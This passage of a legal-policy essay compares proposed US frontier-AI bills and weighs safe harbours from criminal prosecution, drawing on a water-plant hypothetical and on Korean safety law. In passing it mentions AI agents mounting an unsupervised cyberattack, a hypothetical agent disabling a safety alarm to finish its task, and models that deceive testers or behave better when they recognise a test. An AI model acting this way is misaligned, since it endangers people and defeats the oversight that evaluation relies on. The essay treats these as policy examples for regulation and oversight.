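Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service, which distributes congressional press releases. The bill is the closest of the three to Britain's scheme for cars, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that "truly independent monitors"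 inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas. Under his bill, independent verification organisations would examine the models.

Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published the outline of their discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of these provisions would not take effect until 18 months after the bill became law.

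Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. It would set no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws.

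| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed before release | Yes | No general licence, but the government can block a release | No, but the government can block a dangerous model |
| Who examines the model | Independent organisations | Government evaluators | Independent organisations |
| Known criminal offence | None reported | None reported | Wilful breach of an emergency order (July version) |
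| Known shield from prosecution | None reported | None reported | None in the July summary |

### The one crime in the bills

The clearest criminal provision is in the July version of FRONTIER. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Breaking such an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

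Hashim and colleagues do not mention a criminal offence in any of the three bills. Their short newsletter comparison omits the July offence in FRONTIER, however, so it is weak evidence that MONITOR and SAFE AI create no offence. SAFE AI would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, but this appears to mean civil liability.

FRONTIER's offence resembles that of disobeying Ofcom. A developer would receive a written order stating the reasons, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The offence covers only wilful disobedience, which protects a developer that misunderstood the order. A careful company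 would have almost nothing to fear from the offence, since it could avoid prosecution by obeying the order.

Unlike an Ofcom order, this order could come before any breach or release, so it could prevent a first catastrophe as well as later ones. It could also stop an internal test. But the government would have to notice the danger in time, and a developer that caused a disaster before any order was made would not have committed the offence.

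The threshold is also high. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the sort of unsupervised cyberattack that the definition covers, but the damage was contained, and it is doubtful that anyone could have foreseen $1 billion of it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, called the July bill "a visibility bill at heart" with a big stick attached, but the bill's criminal reach is narrow.

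Existing offences might also apply under all three bills. Lying to a federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction is already punishable by up to five years in prison, if the lie is knowing, wilful and material. Any company that deceives a regulator can also face the conspiracy charge brought against Boeing. Once developers have to send test results to the Commerce Department, both offences would cover lies about those results, even if Congress created no new offence. They are narrower than Britain's section 24, because the prosecution has to prove deliberate deceit. A false statement to a private verification organisation would be harder to prosecute under them than one made directly to officials.

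### Would an audit protect a developer?

Under the July version of FRONTIER, a "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

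The first check, like the Illinois audit, would not test whether the framework was good enough, so it would help little in a recklessness trial. The second could be powerful evidence, because the bill treats precautions as good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. A jury would have to answer a similar question in deciding whether a risk was unjustified.

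A developer with a favourable assessment would therefore be hard to convict of recklessness, unless it had hidden something from the assessor. It would still have to persuade a jury, and perhaps undergo a years-long investigation, because the July summary gives audited developers no immunity. The summary also preserves general state laws, so a state prosecutor such as Florida's attorney general could still use the ordinary law on aiding a crime.

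An unfavourable assessment could do the developer a lot of damage. The bill would revoke a verification organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the organisation could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This is in effect a safe harbour for the auditor. It gives the auditor a strong reason to record every serious doubt, which is useful if the developer then fixes the problems. But the auditor also has a reason to recommend far more corrections than anyone could make, and a prosecutor could later cite the one that mattered against the developer.

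The bill does protect some testing. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so sending a prototype to a testing laboratory would not trigger the duties that come with a release. If a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, that alone is not a safety incident the developer must report. Like Britain's scheme for authorised model testing, these exceptions reduce the legal burden on developers looking for problems in their models, but they do not require anyone's permission.

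### Would a licence protect one?

Approval under MONITOR would presumably make it lawful to release the model, but a licence does not normally prevent prosecution for harm that follows. For example, a licensed driver can still be guilty of dangerous driving.

American courts give some protection to people who relied on what the government told them. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer a state commission's questions after its chairman told them they had a right to refuse. A developer that released a model with federal approval could use this principle if federal prosecutors later claimed the release itself was illegal. The principle would help much less against a charge that the developer had been reckless in building the model or had ignored reports of harm after the release. It also wouldn't usually bind state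 prosecutors.

The quality of a licence would depend heavily on who did the testing. The government would rely on verification organisations under MONITOR and FRONTIER, as the FAA relied on Boeing employees to certify planes, though the organisations would be more independent than those employees. FRONTIER would require rules on conflicts of interest and yearly reports to Congress on whether the organisations were independent of the AI industry. But developers would choose which organisation to hire, and one known to fail models might find few customers.

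SAFE AI's evaluators would be better placed to discover what a developer had left out, because they would work inside the company and test the models themselves. A pilot such as Forkner could more easily mislead an FAA group that knew MCAS only from Boeing's descriptions than an evaluator who had run the software. But the government would have to recruit people capable of this work, and the laboratories pay far more.

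SAFE AI would also keep developers liable for what their models do, apparently even if they had passed the government's tests. That liability would give developers a reason to exceed the official standard, which Ofcom's codes don't provide. If Congress later added a crime, it could reasonably exempt approved developers from criminal liability while still allowing claims for damages against them.

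Any such protection should cover only the dangers that the developer disclosed. If the laboratory in the earlier hospital example told the regulator about its leaky filter, and the regulator approved the release anyway, it would be unjust to imprison the chief executive after the gang's attack. But if the laboratory left its testing team's memo out of the application, the regulator did not approve that risk, and the approval should not protect the chief executive.

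## What the cases share, and whether safe harbours reward paperwork

The memo in the hospital example could count against the chief executive only because somebody wrote it. An executive who hears about a danger only in conversation has no document to omit from an application, and may have an otherwise perfect file. One hypothetical case shows that the four kinds of safe harbour treat such an executive very differently.

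### Three executives and one disaster

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs equipment at water-treatment works. One night the agent switches off a chlorine alarm because the alarm keeps interrupting its task. Gas escapes and kills 60 people. Here are three versions of the executive who approved the release:

- **Allen** spent four months testing the agent, fixed the faults she found and never saw it touch an alarm. She kept every result and wrote down her reasons for approving the release.
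- **Brook** ran the same tests, got the same results and fixed the same faults. But his company was small and settled most things by talking. It deleted its test logs after 90 days to save storage, and nobody wrote a risk assessment.
- **Cole** heard from an engineer, in person, that the agent had switched off alarms in 3 of 200 trials. She told the engineer not to write it down and released the agent that week. Her file contains a risk assessment, a signed safety policy, training records and a clean audit, none of which mentions alarms.

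A good law would convict Cole and acquit Allen and Brook.

Under the recklessness floor, the prosecution must prove that the executive knew of a serious and unjustified risk. For the other three devices, we assume that the release and the deaths are enough to convict an executive who lacks the protection. The code used for deemed compliance lists both tests and documents, and following it is conclusive proof of compliance. Advance approval is compulsory, and an applicant who hid a known danger loses the protection that approval gives.

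| | Allen | Brook | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recklessness floor | Acquitted, unless hindsight misleads the jury | Acquitted, with the same risk | Convicted only if the engineer testifies and the jury is sure |
| Reasonable-precautions defence | Acquitted | Probably convicted | Acquitted, unless the warning comes out |
| Deemed compliance | Acquitted | Convicted | Acquitted, even if the warning comes out |
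| Advance approval | Acquitted | Cannot lawfully release the agent | Acquitted, unless the warning comes out |

Cole can escape conviction in every row. Under the recklessness floor, she is guilty in law, but the case against her may rest on one engineer's memory of a conversation that she will deny. The precautions defence makes the engineer's evidence more effective, because Cole has to persuade the jury that her precautions were reasonable and the engineer only has to make the jury doubt it. But if the engineer stays silent, Cole's file will probably be enough to acquit her.

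Deemed compliance produces the worst result. Cole ran the tests set out in the code and completed the documents, so the engineer's evidence makes no legal difference. Advance approval does better because Cole had to tell the regulator what she knew, but somebody still has to discover that she lied.

Brook has thrown away the records that would have proved his care. He and his colleagues can describe their tests to the jury, but the prosecutor will ask why a company that took such care kept no record of it. If the jury cannot decide whether to believe him, he loses under the precautions defence, which he has to prove, but not under the recklessness floor. Making defendants prove their care therefore helps to convict Cole, but it also makes Brook more likely to be convicted.

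Under deemed compliance, Brook loses because he carried out the code's tests but did not produce its documents. The documents have some value because they let the next engineer see which faults the last one found, so an executive who keeps no records is probably a little less careful than he seems. That may justify a fine, but hardly a prison sentence for 60 deaths that better records would not have prevented.

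Brook fares better under compulsory approval. The regulator refuses his application, so he repeats his tests and keeps the results. He loses some months and some money, but he doesn't go to prison. That may be an acceptable result for a product that can kill 60 people.

Allen does well everywhere, but her thorough records could still hurt her under the recklessness floor if one mentions an engineer's vague worry about how the agent handled interruptions. Brook's engineer may have had the same worry, but nobody wrote it down.

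### Why complete files say little about care

Cole's file is easy to produce. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) criticised American corporate law mainly on this ground. In many fields, that law reduced or removed a company's liability if it had an "effective" internal compliance system, such as a code of conduct with training and a reporting line. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, effectiveness depended on whether the company had reasonably designed, implemented and enforced its programme, and a failure to prevent the offence did not by itself prove the programme ineffective.

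Krawiec objects that the outward signs of an effective system are easy to imitate, and that courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether a system really works, particularly after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore adopt these signs, keep breaking the law and pay less when it is caught. Managers may also do this at the company's expense, if they collect the gains from misconduct while shareholders bear most of the losses.

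A complete file can prove little about whether a developer is careful, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose 80% of developers are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones have all the right documents. Learning that a developer has all the documents raises the chance that it is careful only from 80% to 81%. If 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones would pass a surprise test, learning that a developer passed raises that chance from 80% to 92%. A condition separates the two groups only to the extent that careless developers find it harder to meet, and documents are about as easy for both to produce.

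Krawiec also identified a cost to honest companies. Large organisations will always have some violations, however well-meaning their managers, so even a company with a sound culture must buy the expected compliance programmes in case one occurs. The money goes to consultants and lawyers, who have an interest in telling clients that the law requires more of their services. Overdeterrence can also take this form, where useful projects go ahead but companies spend money on compliance that makes nobody safer.

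She argued that the law had come to depend on compliance systems without good evidence that they reduced misconduct, but she did not claim that the systems are useless or that most managers are cynical. The available evidence came mostly from ordinary corporate life, where a judge cannot rerun the events. But an outsider can put an AI model through the same situation a thousand times and count the failures. Her point about what courts can't observe therefore applies better to a developer's management than to its product.

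### How a document becomes the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a subtler process that can occur without bad faith. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work without telling employers exactly what to do, so employers created visible structures such as written policies, equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another as what the law required. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how these structures spread.

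Judges then began to accept the same structures as signs of compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal civil rights opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly referred to employers' policies and procedures without asking whether they worked, and deferred to these policies and procedures most when plaintiffs had little influence. Edelman and her co-authors called this process legal endogeneity. The companies had helped to write the standard by which courts judged them, though they had not conspired to do so. Edelman called the policies and offices symbolic structures because they signalled compliance whether or not they reduced discrimination.

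The same process seems possible in frontier AI. The law uses the word "reasonable", few cases explain what it means, and the largest companies publish safety frameworks that smaller ones copy. A jury that hears an expert describe such a framework as normal practice may treat it as the legal standard. But the 1,024 opinions were in civil cases, many of which a judge decided without a jury. A prosecutor also has far more power to investigate than a worker suing an employer. The opinions show only what judges wrote, so they don't establish that the employers were discriminating.

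### Do compliance programmes change what companies do?

Some research supports the sceptics. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared the ethics programmes of about a hundred large American companies with their records of workplace-safety violations. Companies with fuller programmes did not have fewer violations. However, some companies may have adopted programmes because of their bad records, which would hide a real benefit. Ethics training may also have little bearing on safety violations such as unguarded machines.

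Other studies found that the kind of programme matters. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) tracked 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and measured how the share of women and black people in management changed after each kind of diversity measure. Training managers to avoid bias had the least effect. Making a committee responsible for results had a much larger one, raising the odds of being a manager by 12% to 27% for white women, black women and black men. Because the study followed each workplace over time, its result is stronger evidence than a single comparison between companies.

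Parker and Nielsen reached a compatible conclusion in *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), a survey of 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. Businesses with formal systems reported handling compliance problems somewhat better, but management's commitment and resources also mattered. Because the businesses assessed themselves, the survey is weaker evidence than workplace records.

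The clearest benefits come from physical safety, which is also the area closest to AI accidents. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, an international safety-management standard. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but certified workplaces also went on to have about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. An outside body had to inspect each workplace before certifying it, so written policies alone would not have been enough.

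Inspections alone can reduce injuries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) used a natural experiment in California, where the workplace-safety agency chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. It found that injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with similar ones that the agency could have picked, and it detected no loss of jobs or sales.

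These studies suggest that Krawiec's doubts are too sweeping when applied to safety programmes, though none of the studies tested a safe harbour from prosecution or concerned AI. The programmes with measurable effects made somebody responsible for a result or brought in an outsider to inspect, while Cole's signed policy and training records did neither.

### South Korea puts chief executives' safety systems on trial

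South Korea's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), in force since 27 January 2022, requires the person who runs a business to take measures to establish and implement a safety and health management system, with the staff and budget to prevent accidents. If a breach causes a death, the executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, about $750,000. The company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won, unless it exercised due attention and supervision.

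The Act also covers deaths among the public caused by badly designed or made products. It defines a product as movable property, so a factory robot containing a dangerous AI system would count, but a model that customers use over the internet probably would not.

The word "implementation" should exclude empty paperwork, and the Supreme Court read it that way on 20 October 2026. The case concerned Aricell, a lithium battery maker whose factory burned down in June 2024, killing 23 people. Its chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, relied on the company's written rules and risk assessment plan. According to 최 (2026), in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*, the judges held that such documents do not amount to the required procedure if they ignore the site's particular dangers, in this case lithium that could burn or explode. Aricell had also stopped carrying out the assessments in about 2023.

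Aricell had repeated warnings before the fire. Prosecutors said that batteries had exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022 and that the company had not changed its assessment. Another battery caught fire two days before the disaster, but Aricell still moved others made at the same time to the room where the disaster began.

Aricell also had official approval, if a trade union's account is right. In *아리셀 같은 참사 다신 없게”… ‘현장노동자가 직접 위험성평가 참여’ 개정안 발의*, written for a union newspaper that was campaigning to change the law, 조 (2025) reported that the company had passed the labour ministry's risk assessment until just before the fire, and that officials had named it an excellent workplace three years running. On that account, Aricell kept its approval after it had stopped following the safety practices the approval was supposed to reward.

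The system behind such awards helps to explain how this could happen. *Risk Assessment Accreditation*, a page by KOSHA, the national safety agency, describes a programme of 30,000 accreditation assessments for workplaces with fewer than 100 employees. Few agencies could examine that many workplaces closely. One public energy plant that won the status got three years' recognition, 20% off its accident insurance and exemption from selection for safety inspections (The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Urban Corporation Environmental Energy Division Selected as 'Excellent Workplace'*). If random inspections reduce injuries, as they did in California, exempting a workplace because of its good assessments replaces an effective check with one that may not work.

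Aricell's appeal also exposed the opposite problem, a precise rule that left a gap. Rescuers found 21 of the 23 victims on the second floor, where partitions stood between the work area and the exit. Park's son, a senior manager, was charged with failing to provide an emergency exit there. *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (Jung, 2026) reports that the appeal court read the regulations as requiring one exit for each building that handled hazardous materials, and the first floor had one. The court acquitted him on that charge, but his conviction for negligently causing the deaths stood because the general duty of care covered other failures that the specific rule did not.

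### Why Korean courts acquit

By June 2026, courts had given first verdicts on 228 defendants under the Act, including companies, and had acquitted 16 of them, or 7% (장 (2026), in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*). An earlier review by the National Assembly's research service put the acquittal rate at 10.7%, against 3.1% for criminal cases generally, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. The reported reasons suggest that executives mostly win these cases on grounds other than impressive paperwork, so box-ticking may be a less serious problem than it would be if paperwork were winning them.

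Causation is one of them. A worker at a paving site finished his job and left, then walked back into the area where a roller was operating and was killed by it. The court found that any shortcomings in the company's safety system had no substantial causal link with such an unusual accident, and that missing documents and some gaps in a system were not enough to establish a breach. This account, in The Asia Business Daily's *Yulchon Achieves Three Consecutive Acquittals Under the Serious Accident Punishment Act*, comes from the lawyers who won the case and have services to sell. Still, the court's willingness to overlook an incomplete file would help Brook.

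The appeal court in the Aricell case made a similar distinction. It agreed that Park had set no criteria for evaluating his safety managers, but said nobody had proved that this contributed to the fire. It upheld his conviction for lacking a procedure suited to the site's hazards, a budget for preventing accidents and a plan for explosions. The plan would also have been paperwork, but it would have told people how to get out.

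Courts have also acquitted executives because someone else was in charge of safety. A quarry run by Sampyo collapsed two days after the Act took effect. Prosecutors said the chairman, Jeong Dowon, had condoned and ordered a dangerous digging method, but the court found too little evidence and noted that a separate chief executive controlled the safety staff and their budget (The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*). The court did not convict that chief executive either, because the judge found insufficient evidence that he had ordered work without the required precautions or known about it (The Asia Business Daily's *Court: "The person responsible is the CEO"*). Prosecutors appealed.

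A safety organisation can therefore protect an owner by moving responsibility to someone else, even if it does not prevent the accident. The Supreme Court limited this tactic in the Aricell ruling by looking at who had the final say over staff, organisation and budget, whatever their titles. A head of safety is the responsible person only if they hold comparable authority, and the top executive stays responsible for decisions that the head of safety could not make alone. An AI statute that names a responsible manager would need the same test.

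Lower-ranking staff can still be convicted when the executive is acquitted. In November 2026, a court in Incheon acquitted the head of a cargo-handling company after a towing vehicle crushed a mechanic, but convicted the safety manager and the team leader under other laws and gave them suspended prison sentences (서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026)).

Courts seem to rarely acquit companies for actually running a good safety system. *S.Korea: Main contractor acquitted in fatal worksite collapse* (Hong, 2025) counted five acquittals by May 2025, and the fifth was the only one in which the court expressly found that the main contractor had met its safety duties. This could be because few companies with good systems have fatal accidents, prosecutors drop those cases, or judges are reluctant to approve a system after someone has died. Court statistics do not show which of these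 explanations apply.

### Has the Korean law made work safer?

The research service found in August 2025 that deaths had not fallen significantly, except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees. That exception is weak evidence for the Act, which did not apply to most businesses of that size until January 2024. Injury figures are even less reliable. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, a 2024 study of Korean workers, notes that many workplaces avoid reporting injuries, often to escape punishment. It also found that injuries were related to the safety climate, roughly how seriously people at a workplace take safety. The survey was taken at one moment, so it cannot show which caused which, but it suggests that daily practice matters more than paperwork.

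A fair test of deterrence requires a real threat of punishment, and executives may not have felt one. 장 reports that 98 of the 107 defendants sentenced to prison by June 2026 received suspended sentences. Companies whose convictions were final were fined an average of 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum. On 24 November, a court gave a former head of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel a suspended two-year sentence after five workers died at one plant (김 (2026), in *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*). Park was sentenced to 15 years at his first trial, but the appeal court reduced this to four after overturning some charges and considering his settlements with bereaved families.

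Delay also weakens the threat of punishment, and it prolongs the anxiety of innocent executives. The research service reviewed all 1,252 cases under the Act and found 917 still under investigation. An executive with a sound safety system might wait years to be cleared.

Korea's sentencing commission is considering a normal range of 18 months to four years for deaths, and up to 15 years in the worst cases. Longer sentences would make the quality of the legal test matter more. Korea's experience so far shows that judges can see through a generic document, at least when a company has ignored repeated explosions, but not that they could do so in a closer case or that executives have changed their behaviour.

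### Conditions that are harder to fake

Drafters can add conditions that Cole would fail and Allen would meet. But each condition that a court must interpret makes Allen less sure that she is protected, which brings back some of the fear the safe harbour was meant to remove.

**Testing whether procedures worked** answers Krawiec most directly, but it also reduces certainty the most. After 60 deaths, any jury will be tempted to conclude that the procedures failed. The American guidelines are meant to prevent that inference, but they leave the court to decide what "generally effective" means. The Korean Supreme Court asks a narrower question, whether a procedure dealt with the specific hazards of the site, and the answer is easier to predict. This test works for known hazards, such as burning lithium, but less well for an ability that a new model has never shown before.

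Developers can regain certainty if the practical test is held before release. Cole's agent switched off alarms in 1.5% of trials. An inspector who ran 200 similar trials would have about a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, without needing the engineer or Cole's documents. With 20 trials the chance falls to 26%, so a token test would probably miss it. The statute or a regulator could specify the number of trials and the pass mark in advance, so Allen would know before release whether she qualified. The inspector would still have to think of testing the alarms, and some models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

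**Losing protection on actual knowledge.** If a code stopped protecting anyone who ignored a known danger, the engineer's evidence would matter, which would correct the worst result in the table. Allen would lose little certainty if the rule applied only to executives who knew of a particular serious danger and did nothing substantial to reduce it. Knowing that models sometimes fail would not be enough. "Substantial" is vague, but much less vague than a general duty to take reasonable care.

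Like a recklessness floor, this rule rewards executives who avoid bad news. Treating deliberate avoidance as knowledge would help, but courts would then have to infer another state of mind. A separate duty to run specified tests would deal with most of the problem more simply.

**Full disclosure.** If approval covers only what the applicant disclosed, as with American health-care opinions, a jury has to decide only whether Cole withheld something she knew. It is unclear, though, what is important enough to disclose. A nervous developer may send 10,000 pages and bury the result that matters. Requiring a specific list of test results and a summary of unresolved staff objections would reduce this uncertainty. Honest omissions also need protection, or Allen could lose her approval over one missing page.

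**Independent audit.** An audit costs a developer money and takes time, but it adds little legal uncertainty if the auditor reports before the release and applies published criteria. Auditors may, however, favour whoever pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second measurement. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

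The experiment combined three changes, so it cannot show which one had the largest effect. Measuring chimney emissions is also simpler than judging an AI system. But the experiment is rare evidence that a better audit changed conduct as well as reports. The three changes would be easy to copy, though a law that lets developers choose and pay their own auditors includes none of them.

Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, supports letting companies design their own risk practices while public bodies verify their claims. This is sensible for a law meant to gather evidence, but it is a weaker basis for immunity from prosecution because a company can pass by following a weak plan. The Illinois audits have the same limit, as did Cole's clean audit.

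**Expiry dates.** A standard for last year's models can protect a developer who knows that it is out of date. Yockey (2012) similarly criticised American enforcement against foreign bribery for encouraging fixed programmes that could not deal with a changing risk. An expiry date forces a review, but the developer cannot know what will replace the standard or whether the regulator will be late. If a code lapsed with no successor, Allen could lose her protection. A short extension would prevent that, but officials should not be able to keep renewing it to avoid the review. Protection for past releases should survive expiry, unless the developer has since learned of a new danger and left the system running.

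**Excluding plans that a company published but did not follow** reduces certainty the least, because the developer wrote the plan and can check whether it is keeping to it. This condition would have excluded Aricell, which stopped carrying out its own assessments, but not Cole, who followed her plan perfectly. It should continue to apply after release, unlike the one in Illinois's SB 3444, and should ignore trivial lapses such as a review held a week late. It rewards modest promises, though, since a developer that promises to test thoroughly and misses one test does worse than a developer that promises almost nothing. The law therefore has to set minimum contents for the plan.

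These conditions mostly help to catch Cole, and several would make Brook's position worse by requiring more records. Brook needs a lighter burden of proof or another way to show what he did, and AI allows one that most industries lack. If the law required developers to preserve each released model and its safeguards, independent experts could rerun the tests Brook described and check whether they gave the results he remembered. This would be expensive, and Slabe notes that METR, which evaluates frontier models, has described how complex and costly it would be to investigate an AI system's pattern of harmful conduct. But a preserved model is much harder to embellish than a risk assessment, and the prosecutor could also use it in Cole's case.
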